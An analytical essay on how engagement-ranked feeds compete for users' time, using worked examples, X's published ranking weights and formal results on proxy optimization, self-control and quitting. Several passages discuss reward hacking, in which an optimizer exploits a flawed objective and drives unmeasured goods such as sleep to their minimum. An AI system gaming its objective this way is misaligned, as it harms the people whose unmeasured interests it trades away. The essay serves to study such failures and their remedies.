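# Engagement-Optimized Recommender Systems and the Competition for Users' Time

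## What a feed optimizes and why time is a shared budget

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees, usually by predicting what the user will do with them. Recommender systems fill the For You feeds on TikTok and X, choose the next video on YouTube and rank the products in an Amazon search. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding social media recommendation algorithms* describes them as "the engine that makes Facebook and YouTube what they are".

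Most social platforms rank for engagement, which means measured user activity such as time spent, views, clicks, likes and return visits. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, session length and return visits represent attention, which these companies sell to advertisers. The exact targets differ between companies and have changed over the years.

Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what people want from it. People open a feed to be amused, to learn something or to keep up with friends. They also want things that no feed measures, such as a full night's sleep or an unhurried dinner. An omitted good is something users value that the proxy leaves out. Leaving it out may do little harm if it doesn't compete with what the proxy measures. But sleep competes with scrolling because both take time, and the day has a fixed amount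 of it. Feeds, which billions of people use, are therefore a test of a more general claim that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell formalized in 2020, that optimizing a measured good does the most damage when the omitted goods depend on the same fixed resource.

### How a feed is produced

A large platform holds far more items than a model could score while a user waits. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) explain in *Agentic AI* that the standard design has two stages because catalogs run to hundreds of millions of items. The first stage retrieves a set of candidates, and the second ranks them.

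*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how one of China's largest short-video apps, with more than 400 million daily users, selects videos. When someone opens the app, the system narrows a pool of billions of videos to several million candidates. It scores each candidate using features of the video, the context (place, season, time of day) and the user's embedding, a long list of numbers that summarizes the tastes implied by past behavior. The score is a weighted combination of predictions about how long the user will watch and whether the user will like or share the video. The company sets the weights to suit its business goals. The system sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the phone, and further swiping sends a new request.

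In its simplest form the score is a sum:

score = (weight 1 × predicted action 1) + (weight 2 × predicted action 2) + …

In 2023, Twitter became the first major social media platform to release a formula of this type, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. The company, now called X, still describes its final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. Documentation of X's code on Mintlify also lists negative weights for the predicted chance that a user will block, mute or report the author.

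Suppose a platform gives a weight of 1 to a like, 10 to a share, 0.05 to each second of expected viewing and −20 to a tap on "not interested". It has to choose two of three videos to show.

| Video | Chance of like | Chance of share | Expected seconds | Chance of "not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode of a serial | 0.04 | 0.01 | 60 | 0.03 | 2.54 |
| Friend's holiday clip | 0.40 | 0.01 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
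| Cooking tip | 0.10 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.01 | 0.85 |

The serial and the holiday clip go into the feed and the cooking tip stays out. If the company drops the term for seconds, the holiday clip ranks first with 0.50, the cooking tip second with 0.10 and the serial last with −0.46. The ranking changes because the weights differ, while the predictions stay the same.

The sum has no term for the user's sleep. The Chinese app's model takes the time of day as an input, but uses it to predict what the user will watch. If people are more likely to finish longer videos at one in the morning, the model gives those videos higher scores at that hour.

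Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reported that X published its working weights in August 2026, together with the code that ranks and filters the For You feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post and so a weak source, counts about sixty predictions per post. It lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for a copied link, 0.004 for a second of viewing and −234 for a report. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, also gives a copied link forty times the weight of a like.

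Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports the post has already received. Rare actions get large weights partly because their predicted chances are so small. With the August weights, a predicted ten seconds of viewing adds 0.04 to a post's score, as much as an 8 percent chance of a like. The weights change over time, so any figure needs a date. Mick recorded in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" moved from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September.

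### Attention and time as scarce resources

Long before social media, Herbert Simon argued that information consumes the attention of its recipients. His *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) remains the best-known statement of the idea. He illustrated it with a pair of rabbits his neighbors had bought, in a passage quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). As the rabbits multiply, lettuce runs short and somebody has to allocate it. In the same way, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon added that most of the cost of information falls on the reader, and suggested that his friends include their reading time when working out what *The New York Times* cost them. The answer alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel, and he allowed that the benefits might still outweigh the costs.

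In another passage that Conversable Economist reprints, Simon wrote that an information system relieves an organization only if it absorbs more information than it produces, and that its aim should be to cut the time a manager must spend receiving information. A feed meets the first condition by filtering several million candidates down to twenty. But an engagement score favors items that keep people watching, so a successful feed tends to increase the time they spend receiving information. The comparison is limited because a manager reads reports in order to do something else, while many people open a feed for pleasure.

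Karl Deutsch, a discussant at the same session, thought attention was more complicated than a single quantity. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) summarizes his view that paying attention involves recognizing a target, tracking it, interpreting it, choosing a response, carrying it out and learning from the result. An hour of idle scrolling takes up as much of the day as an hour on a tax return, but much less effort. The attention budget is the limited time and attention that a person can divide among activities in a day, and time is much easier to measure than attention.

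Economics already had a theory of time when Simon spoke. In the traditional account, households buy goods and get satisfaction from them directly. Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, assumed instead that households combine goods with time to produce the things they want, which he called commodities. Sleep was one of his examples. It takes a bed, a house, perhaps pills, and time. The hours obey a constraint:

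T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₘ = T − T_w

Here T is the total time available, T_w is time at work, and T₁ to Tₘ are the times spent on each of the other activities. The full cost of an activity is its market price plus the opportunity cost of the time it uses, which is the value of the best alternative use of that time.

The full price of using a free app is mostly the opportunity cost of the user's time. *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's model to Facebook and Instagram. It defines the full price of a minute as the opportunity cost of time, plus any money price (zero here), plus the annoyance of the ads. In the model, if people cannot change their working hours, any time a feed gains must come from the rest of their non-working time.

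### Slots in a feed and hours in a day

Discussions of feeds often confuse two budgets, the number of slots in the feed and the user's time. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X gathers a few thousand posts for each request, selects 50 and shows 35. If the platform moves one post into the feed, another drops out. Luo and colleagues studied a campaign in which a Chinese app raised the scores of short clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. The app added a constant to those scores between 1 and 5 a.m., and each clip that cleared the threshold pushed another video out of the feed. Competition for slots matters to creators and to the variety of what users see, but it doesn't directly affect how long anyone sleeps.

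The other budget is the 24 hours of the day, for which the feed competes with the rest of a person's life. Unlike slots, which refill with every request, those hours are fixed. A typical user of the Chinese app receives about 400 videos a day, watches some 120 of them for at least five seconds and spends roughly 1.8 hours in the app. Another hour there would bring a couple of hundred more slots, but that hour would have to come from something else. Light users may never run out of slots. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* put the average X user at 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed, fewer than a single request now delivers.

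Changing what fills a feed's slots can still change how long people use the app. The sleep campaign did not change the size of each batch, but it raised total use of the app by 2.18 percent and use between 1 and 5 a.m. by 14.75 percent. Luo and colleagues attribute this to an unmet taste for celebrity videos that the system detected and continued to satisfy. A study that measured only changes in the mix of content would have missed the effect on time.

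### Why minutes are zero-sum and value may not be

Time use is zero-sum because the day has a fixed length. Someone who spends 30 more minutes on a feed must spend 30 fewer on everything else combined. Displacement is the reduction in one activity caused by time spent on another. The diversion ratio is the share of time leaving one activity that goes to a given alternative. These ratios add up to one across all alternatives, including work.

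Spending more time on a feed doesn't necessarily leave a person worse off, because the result depends on what the replaced activities were worth to them. Suppose that a minute of the feed is worth 3 units to someone, a minute of television 2 and a minute of sleep 6. If 30 added minutes of feed replace 20 minutes of television and 10 of sleep, the person gains 90 units and gives up 100, a net loss of 10. If they replace 25 minutes of television and 5 of sleep, the person gives up only 80, a net gain of 10. A better feed may also improve the time the person already spent on it, which is a benefit even if they spend no more time there.

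Activities also overlap. People scroll on the bus or in front of the television, so the same minute serves two purposes. Becker dealt with this in a footnote by assuming that such joint costs can be divided fully and uniquely among the commodities. This simplifies the algebra but is hard to apply to an actual evening. Some omitted goods also arise partly inside the app. A student who messages a friend for ten minutes spends that time on both the phone and the friendship, so logging all ten minutes as lost to relationships may get the direction of the effect wrong.

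### The argument in four links

The case that engagement ranking harms people by taking their time depends on four claims.

1. The system raises engagement.
2. The added engagement takes added time.
3. That time comes from omitted goods.
4. The loss exceeds the gain.

A feed could also harm people without taking more of their time, for example by showing them frightening or false content. Evidence of such harm does not support this argument about time.

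Published code can show which predicted actions a ranking rewards, but it cannot establish that the system raises engagement, because that depends on what users would have done with a different feed. When Twitter released its code, the Knight First Amendment Institute found that only the company could answer some questions, and only if it had run an A/B test, an experiment that shows different versions to randomly chosen users. Such experiments are the best evidence, but their results depend on what the ranking is compared with. A ranking may produce much more engagement than a chronological feed but only slightly more than last year's ranking.

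Users can engage more without spending more time in the app. For example, X gives large weights to replies and copied links when it ranks posts, and users could reply and copy links more often in the same twenty minutes. To test whether a change to the feed increases time spent, researchers need to compare total minutes in the app across randomized groups, preferably over weeks, because a new feature may attract people only briefly before they lose interest.

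An app's own log cannot show where those minutes came from. Finding out requires phone monitors that cover every app, time diaries or sleep records. A correlation between phone use and lost sleep is not enough, because people who cannot sleep also pick up their phones. Goodman and colleagues paid users to cut back on Facebook or Instagram and tracked their phone use with a monitor. Most of the freed time went to other apps, but 39 percent of the time taken from Facebook and 29 percent of the time taken from Instagram went offline. The monitor could not distinguish sleep from television in the offline share, and minutes freed by a payment may not return to the activities that originally lost them. Goodman and colleagues had worked on Meta's behalf in the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case, where Meta argued that it competes broadly for people's time, but Meta did not fund the paper.

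The final claim, that users lose overall, requires a measure of value. Economists often start from revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. On that assumption, the payment that would persuade people to give up time on an app measures what the time is worth to them. Goodman and colleagues estimate a net benefit of about $3.40 a day for the average Facebook user and $2.10 for the average Instagram user. If revealed preference held without exception, the claim would fail almost by definition, because people would move time to a feed only when it was worth more to them than what it replaced.

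The argument therefore needs a reason why users' choices would differ from their interests. One possible reason is a self-control problem, meaning that people use something more than they would want to on reflection. Users who cut back when paid to do so may still have had this problem, since Becker noted that even impulsive and habit-bound households tend to consume less of something when its cost rises. Researchers can survey people about how much they would like to use an app, but respondents can say "less" without having to act on it. Offering people a way to limit their own future use is a stricter test, because those who accept give up some freedom to use the app later. Researchers can also pay a random group to leave an app and then measure their sleep and mood, but this compares the whole app with no app, while the argument concerns the extra minutes that ranking adds.

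## Theory: one budget shared by a measured good and unmeasured goods

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer rewards the tasks it can measure, workers shift effort away from the tasks it can't. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply that result to AI systems, whose effort is also finite. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a more extreme case, in which a person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of the things the person values, and the machine pursues it without limit when resources are scarce.

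### The model

The model describes the world as a list of L numbers, s₁ to s_L, called attributes. Each stands for something the person values. For someone with a phone, the attributes could be sleep, time with other people and time on a feed. The model has four more parts:

- The utility U is what the state is really worth to the person. It rises whenever any attribute rises.
- The constraint C keeps track of the budget. A state is feasible only if C ≤ 0, and C also rises with every attribute, so more of anything uses up more of the budget.
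- The proxy set contains the attributes that the objective mentions, which are fewer than L. The machine maximizes a proxy utility that rises with each of these attributes and ignores the rest.
- Each attribute has a lower bound, a floor below which it cannot fall.

From its initial state, the machine moves through feasible states, continually increasing the proxy utility toward the highest reachable value. The results do not depend on the algorithm it uses.

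### Why omitted goods fall to their floors

According to Theorem 1, if the machine settles at some state, every attribute outside the proxy set is at its lower bound there. The proof trades an unmeasured attribute for a measured one. Suppose the proxy contains only feed time, and the machine has settled while sleep is still above its lower bound. Because C rises with every attribute, lowering sleep slightly brings C below zero and frees part of the budget. Spending that part on feed time raises the proxy utility, so the machine had not reached the maximum. The same trade is possible until sleep reaches its lower bound.

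This proof does not use U. Sleep falls to its floor however much the person values it, because the machine does not use that value.

In the peer reviews that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), an anonymous reviewer complained that the assumptions that C and U strictly increase were "doing a lot of work". That is true, but how much it matters depends on the application. When the budget is a day, the assumption about C is close to a fact, because time spent on one activity is taken from others. The assumption about U is weaker, because few people would want fourteen hours of sleep even if it took no time from anything else.

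Theorem 1 also does not show that anyone ends up worse off. The final state may still be better than the initial one if the floors are high or if the person began with far too little of the measured good.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2's condition for serious harm is that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact. Here, compact means that the set includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, a large enough move in any direction leads either to a state that the budget rules out or to one that the person would hate.

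Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the following result: whichever attributes the proxy omits, optimizing it eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level, provided that the minimum value of an omitted attribute is low enough. The requirement of a low minimum matters a good deal for feeds.

To explain which situations meet the condition, they define the sensitivity of an attribute as

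sensitivity of i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Sensitivity is the utility gained from a little more of the attribute, divided by the amount of budget that increase uses. It falls as an attribute grows if people get less out of each additional unit, or if each additional unit uses more of the budget. In either case, an exchange that was worthwhile at first becomes a bad one later.

### The content-recommendation example

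Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender. Its four attributes are ad revenue (A), engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The scarce resource is the users' attention. Utility is the plain sum of the four,

U = s_A + s_B + s_C + s_D

and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The squares make each further unit of an attribute more expensive than the last.

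Start at (1, 1, 7, 7), which uses the whole budget because 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100. The proxy contains revenue and engagement only. If the two grow together, and diversity and well-being shrink together to pay for them, the system passes through these states:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
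| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy works well at first. Revenue and engagement start out scarce, so another unit of either uses little attention, and true utility rises from 16 to 20, the highest value of any feasible state. After that, proxy utility keeps rising while true utility falls, so someone watching only the proxy would not see the decline.

The final value is about 2 below the start and 6 below the peak, a modest loss. The loss cannot get larger because the constraint squares diversity, so pushing diversity below zero would use up attention instead of freeing it, and the optimization stops lowering it at zero. The example therefore shows the rise and fall of the general theory but only a bounded loss. The unlimited loss in Theorem 2 requires a constraint that keeps loosening as an omitted attribute falls, which the model assumes but this constraint violates.

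The utility U here is also the system designer's, and the designer values ad revenue for its own sake, which users have no reason to do. We can judge whether a feed serves its users only if U includes what they value.

### A day of sixteen hours

Take someone who divides 16 hours among sleep, other people and a feed, with the remaining eight fixed by work. Suppose the value of the day is

U = 8 ln(sleep) + 6 ln(people) + 2 ln(feed)

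where each quantity is in hours and ln is the natural logarithm, which rises quickly at first and then ever more slowly. The weights are invented, so the results are not estimates for any real person. The platform measures feed time alone. Whatever the feed gains comes from sleep and people in the proportion 8 to 6.

| Feed hours | Sleep hours | People hours | Utility | Sensitivity of feed | Sensitivity of sleep and of people |
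|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.57 | 6.43 | 28.35 | 2.00 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 8.00 | 6.00 | 28.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6.86 | 5.14 | 28.00 | 0.50 | 1.17 |
| 8 | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23.71 | 0.25 | 1.75 |

Because the budget is counted in hours, the sensitivities show what an extra hour would be worth, at the going rate, in each use.

Each row doubles the feed time of the row above. Because the feed's value is logarithmic in time, each doubling adds the same amount, 1.39. The loss in value from sleep and company grows, because each doubling takes more hours than the last from activities that are already scarcer. Going from one hour to two lowers their value by 0.97, so the person comes out ahead, but going from two to four lowers it by 2.16, and going from four to eight lowers it by 5.68.

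Losses are tiny near the best point. This person loses 0.017 units from an extra quarter of an hour beyond two hours, and 0.38 units, about 23 times as much, from an extra quarter of an hour beyond eight. A platform could therefore overshoot slightly and leave its users almost as well off, and the difference would be hard to detect in a survey or an experiment. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the known cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in its objective, as typically benign. These cases could be mild because the systems went only a short way past the best point, or because the flaws were unimportant.

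The example satisfies the condition of Theorem 2 once the attributes are the logarithms of the hours, s = ln(time). Sleep of one hour is then s = 0, and sleep close to zero hours is a large negative number. Utility becomes a straight sum,

U = 8s₁ + 6s₂ + 2s₃

and the constraint becomes

C = e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃) − 16 ≤ 0

where each exponential turns an attribute back into hours. C now rises with every attribute over its whole range, as the theorem requires.

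The set is compact because it is bounded and includes its boundary. No activity can take more than 16 hours, so no attribute can exceed ln 16, or about 2.77. If a day is to be worth at least 20 units, then even if people and feed could both reach that maximum at once, 8s₁ must be at least 20 − 8 × 2.77, which requires at least about 46 minutes of sleep. The same reasoning puts a lower limit on the other two attributes and works for any level of utility, so the set is bounded. It includes its boundary because both functions are continuous.

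A machine with full control of this person's day could therefore lower their utility without limit. With 15 hours of feed, utility is −4.1, and with 15 hours and 54 minutes it is −36.3. No real person suffers an infinite loss, and other things would intervene long before the fifteenth hour, so the logarithm is a reasonable guide to moderate changes but a poor one to extreme changes.

### How much of the day a platform controls

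A recommender can choose the next video, but it cannot force anyone to stay awake. A NeurIPS reviewer similarly objected that the paper's model assumes a machine that can take arbitrary actions, while real systems have narrow tasks. NeurIPS accepted the paper despite doubts about how well its results apply to current systems.

Wang and Huang's version is more useful here because it allows for partial control. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. Its behavior follows a mixture of the evaluation and the true objective, and a number λ between 0 and 1 gives the evaluation's share. The effective weight on each dimension is

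measured: λ × (reward weight) + (1 − λ) × (true weight)

unmeasured: (1 − λ) × (true weight)

For a feed, one can read λ as the platform's share of influence over the user's day and 1 − λ as the user's own share. This reading is loose, since Wang and Huang had in mind a single AI system and its training.

For the 16-hour day, the formula gives a distortion that is mild at first and grows with λ. Suppose the platform rewards feed time at its true weight of 2. With λ at 0, the person spends 2 hours on the feed. At 0.5, this rises to 3.6 hours, with a utility loss of only 0.5. At 0.9, it rises to 9.4 hours, with a loss of 7.5. The feed's weight stays at its true value throughout, so the feed gains time only because the other two activities have lost part of their weight. (Wang and Huang require functions that start at zero, which the logarithm does not, but their rule for dividing the budget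 still applies.)

Wang and Huang also distinguish between goods that the agent reduces and those it abandons. If the first bit of effort on a dimension is extremely productive, as the first hour of sleep surely is, the agent keeps putting some effort into it even when nobody measures it, as long as λ is below 1. If the first bit is less productive than that, the agent may abandon the dimension. On this account, a feed that competes with both sleep and an occasional hobby would shorten the sleep and might eliminate the hobby.

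### Omitted goods that use none of the budget

The exchange in the proof of Theorem 1 works only if reducing the omitted good frees a resource that the measured good can use. A user's savings don't meet this condition if the app is free, its ads sell nothing and working hours are fixed, because lowering savings then frees no time for the feed. Optimizing the proxy therefore doesn't push savings up or down, even though the proxy omits savings just as it omits sleep.

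In the 16-hour day, eight hours of feed lower utility by 5.06 from its best value when they come out of sleep and time with people. If the feed instead drew on a separate stock of hours, leaving eight for sleep and six for people, utility would rise by 2.77. The two cases differ only in where the feed's hours come from. Scrolling on a bus is fairly close to the second case, as long as the passenger would otherwise have stared out of the window.

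A proxy can do harm even when it shares no budget with what it omits. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes, without any budget, how a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize it. It writes the goal as the proxy plus a discrepancy, G = M + ξ, and examines G among cases with ever higher values of M. Depending on how the discrepancy behaves, the goal may rise to its maximum along with the proxy or fall to its minimum. In a feed, if the system overestimates how much people will enjoy certain videos, those videos crowd the top of the ranking, and the user has a worse half hour even though the feed takes no time from their sleep.

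Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a stronger result of this type. They consider proxies that must match true utility to within a small tolerance almost everywhere, and show that however strict this requirement is, some proxy meets it and still leads to the worst possible state when fully optimized. They construct such a proxy by adding a very thin spike to the true utility function at its lowest point, so that the worst state gets the highest score. They concede that this proxy is not particularly natural, and that they have shown only that it exists, not that training is likely to produce it.

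Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems do not establish that optimization does the most damage when goods share a resource, because they do not compare shared budgets with other sources of failure. They do support the claim that damage occurs more regularly under a shared budget. Cross and colleagues need a specially built proxy to reach disaster, but with a shared budget and low floors, any proxy that leaves something out is enough, even one as ordinary as minutes of viewing.

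### Constant values, floors and goods that grow with engagement

If the value of each hour never changed, so that U = 8 × sleep + 6 × people + 2 × feed, each hour moved to the feed would add 2 to U and take away about 7.1. U would fall at a constant rate, with no early gain. If the feed's weight were 9, every hour moved there would raise U and the proxy would never fail. When the gain and loss per hour are constant, the proxy is either right throughout or wrong throughout, and the condition of Theorem 2 does not hold.

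Linear utility alone is not enough to produce this result, because the costs can still be nonlinear. The content example has linear utility and squared costs. The 16-hour day has the same form in logarithms, where the diminishing value of an hour becomes a rising cost. For feeds, the main empirical question is how quickly an hour of sleep or time with other people becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. Someone who replaces a third hour of television with a second hour of videos may be close to the linear case.

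Floors limit the loss even when values do change. Tiredness, for example, sets a floor on sleep. If the person in the example never sleeps less than six hours and never spends less than four with other people, the feed can take at most six hours, and utility cannot fall below 26.24. That is 2.5 units below the best value, whereas the loss in the theorem is unlimited.

Quitting sets another limit. The example cannot represent it, because ln(0) makes a day without the feed infinitely bad. Replacing the last term with 2 ln(1 + feed) fixes this. The best amount of feed is now about 1 hour and 8 minutes, and a day with more than about 2 hours and 45 minutes is worse than a day with none. A user who could compare days with and without the feed, and who quit as soon as the feed did more harm than good overall, would not end up worse off than without it. But between those two figures, the user would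 stay even though less time on the feed would be better for them. Models of self-control and quitting address how well people make such comparisons and whether they act on them.

Some unmeasured goods increase with engagement. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that economists call two tasks substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. Sleep and scrolling are substitutes. Friendship is harder to classify, since an app can help people find friends and arrange to meet.

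Suppose a quarter of all feed time goes into messages that count fully as time with people. The best amount of feed time in the 16-hour day then rises from 2 hours to about 2.6, and the loss at eight hours drops from 5.06 to 2.86. Wang and Huang conclude more generally that effort spent on measured dimensions also benefits the unmeasured dimensions correlated with them. This reduces the distortion, but some remains as long as any unmeasured dimension is imperfectly correlated with the measured ones. In the example, sleep still falls to 4.6 hours when the feed takes eight.

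### Measuring everything with the wrong weights

Adding the missing goods to the objective may not be enough, because a simplified objective can include every attribute and still misstate what each is worth. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, also studies when maximizing a proxy does harm. Cross and colleagues report that he found Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result insightful but thought it covered too few kinds of proxy.

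Cross and colleagues analyze this case for a bounded set of feasible states. Their proxy rises with every attribute that people care about, but the rates at which it trades one attribute for another may be wrong. A machine that maximizes this proxy reaches a point on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing. The worst possible outcome is the worst point on that frontier, because every point on it maximizes some proxy of this kind.

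In their example, an AI system manages a restaurant's ingredient budget and is designed to value both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction. Expensive ingredients please customers but leave money for fewer meals. Even an objective that rises with both can be highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as the budget allows and customers get no satisfaction.

A guarantee of reaching the frontier is worth very little when the budget is a day, because every division that uses all 16 hours lies on the frontier. Suppose a platform added sleep and time with other people to its objective, with a weight of 1 each against 6 for the feed. The highest-scoring day would then have 12 hours of feed, 2 of sleep and 2 with other people, and its true utility would be 14.67. Including sleep in the score keeps it from disappearing, but how much remains depends on its weight. Some proxies with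 wrong weights do little harm, and Cross and colleagues do not estimate how common the harmful ones are.

### What the remedies would mean for a feed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, one of which is to forbid the machine from changing any attribute that the objective omits. With those attributes fixed, any change that raises the proxy also raises true utility, so over-optimization cannot occur.

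For a feed, this would mean that sleep and time with people stay where they are. With those hours fixed, the feed could not take up more of the 16-hour day, so the platform would have to compete by offering better videos in the same minutes. The rule also preserves each person's starting split of the day, so someone who starts at one hour on the feed would miss the benefit of a second, and someone who starts at four would go on sleeping 6.9 hours.

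A NeurIPS reviewer thought that holding omitted attributes constant was often undesirable, even if it were easy. In the reviewer's example, a machine whose objective omits the height of a growing tree would have to keep cutting the tree back to hold its height constant. Similarly, if a user began spending evenings with a new partner, a feed would have to win those evenings back to keep the user's time with people at its original level. A more sensible rule would forbid only decreases. Under either rule, the platform would have to observe sleep, or at least a stand-in such as a long gap in phone use at night, and check the result. Intending to protect an omitted good is not enough, as use between 1 and 5 a.m. went up after the bedtime campaign on the Chinese app.

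The other remedy is to update the proxy. At regular intervals, the person checks the state of the world and gives the machine a new objective, keeps the old one or switches the machine off. This does not protect against a wasteful machine, which could destroy much of an omitted good between inspections for a tiny gain in the measured one. In that worst case, the only safe choice is to switch the machine off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is efficient, taking from the omitted goods only what it transfers to the measured ones.

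Under that assumption, they prove that the proxy should contain the attributes with the highest current sensitivities. Optimizing it then improves true utility, at least for small changes. For the person who spends one hour on the feed, feed time is the right target, because another hour there is worth 2 and another hour elsewhere is worth 0.93. At two hours, all the sensitivities are equal, and the platform should stop increasing feed time. At four hours, sleep and time with people are the right targets, and a good update would make the system shorten its sessions.

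The two remedies also work together. At each step, the machine trades the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one, holding the others fixed. For example, if the feed starts at four hours and time with people stays at 5.14, the best split of the remaining 10.86 hours raises sleep to 8.7 hours, lowers the feed to 2.2, and increases utility from 28.00 to 28.67. The next exchange would move some time to people, and repeated exchanges lead to the best division of the day.

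All of this requires knowing the sensitivities. The same reviewer pointed out that computing them requires both U and C, and that anyone who knew U could use it as the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell replied that they did not mean to suggest that the remedies were easy to implement. But rough knowledge may be enough. For example, a platform can infer that an hour of sleep has a high value for users who scroll until three in the morning on weekdays, even if it does not know the exact value.

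The guarantee also holds only if the machine changes little between updates. A platform can raise watch time within days of altering a ranking, while a gradual loss of sleep or friends may take months to show up in any data. The updates must also follow the user's interests. Platforms already revise their objectives often, as X does with its weights. If the company revises the weights to earn more from advertising, the guarantee doesn't apply, even though the process resembles the remedy in the model.

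Cross and colleagues favor weakening the optimization itself. They point to quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. These pick from the best-scoring fraction of actions instead of always taking the top one. Such a feed might draw its videos at random from the highest-scoring tenth of candidates. It would probably hold people for less time, without anyone having to measure their sleep. But it would also discard some videos that users would have been glad to see, and its score would still not distinguish a user who had watched for two hours from one who had watched for four.

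## Theory: users with limited self-control and platforms that compete for time

In the 16-hour day, a user who quits once a feed does more harm than good can still spend longer on it than they should. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can happen to a user who is free to leave after every video. It compares the user to a party guest with a bowl of potato chips in front of them, who could stop at any chip but may eat nearly all of them while hoping the host will move the bowl.

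### Two selves and a stream of videos

The model splits the user into two decision-makers. One is reflective and looks ahead, while the other is impulsive and reacts only to the video on the screen. Four quantities describe a session:

- v is the average value of a video to the reflective self.
- W is the opportunity cost of one more video, for example the value of the sleep it replaces.
- q is the probability, after each video, that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to it.
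- p is the probability that a video appeals to the impulsive self. When one does, the user goes straight on to the next without considering whether to leave.

Kleinberg and colleagues call q the span of the content and p its "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self wants to watch. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. In the second, the reflective self has had enough, but it can leave only when the impulsive self loses interest. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each costs W, because the user gives up the alternative and gets nothing in return. Adding the two phases gives

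expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected utility of a visit is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

### Longer sessions with opposite effects

Suppose that v is 1.5, W is 1, q is 0.9 and p is 0. The user watches ten videos on average and gains 0.5 from each, for a utility of 5. The company then changes the feed in a way that raises only p.

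| p | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

Each unwanted video lowers the user's utility by 1, the value of the time it takes. On average, the user is still at least as well off as without the app, but any unwanted videos leave them worse off than if they had left after the ten they wanted.

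Now suppose p stays at 0 and q rises to 14/15 (about 0.933). Sessions again grow from 10 to 15 videos, but the user wants all 15, and utility rises from 5 to 7.5.

The omitted goods enter the model through W, which stays constant during a session. This is a simplification, since an hour of sleep becomes more valuable as sleep gets scarcer. If W rose during the night, users would give up more to watch the later videos than the earlier ones.

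### How much time a feed can take before users quit

As p rises, session length climbs steadily to 15 videos and then drops to zero, so a company that tracked only session length would see improvement until its users left. Kleinberg and colleagues call this drop "cold turkey", and prove that when only p varies, the value that maximizes session length leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero.

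Quitting limits how much time a feed can take, because the unwanted videos cannot cost more than the wanted ones earned. Rearranging the two formulas gives the longest possible session as

(v/W) × 1/(1 − q)

In the example, v/W is 1.5, so the feed can extend a session from ten videos to fifteen, and at most a third of the session is unwanted. If v were 3, the feed could extend the session to thirty videos, with two-thirds of them unwanted. Better content therefore lets a platform take more unwanted time. A lower W has the same effect, though people with little else to do also lose less with each video.

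This limit holds only if users accurately estimate what a visit is worth on average, though they do not need to know p or q. Someone who forgets each evening how the last one ended could keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off.

### Why good intentions are not enough

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy. The platform still makes mistakes because it observes how long people stay but not what they get out of it. If sessions grow from 10 to 13 videos, either p or q may have risen, and the platform cannot tell which from behavior within the session. A volunteer who built a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed would face the same problem. Giving up advertising would therefore not fix a feed that still ranked by engagement.

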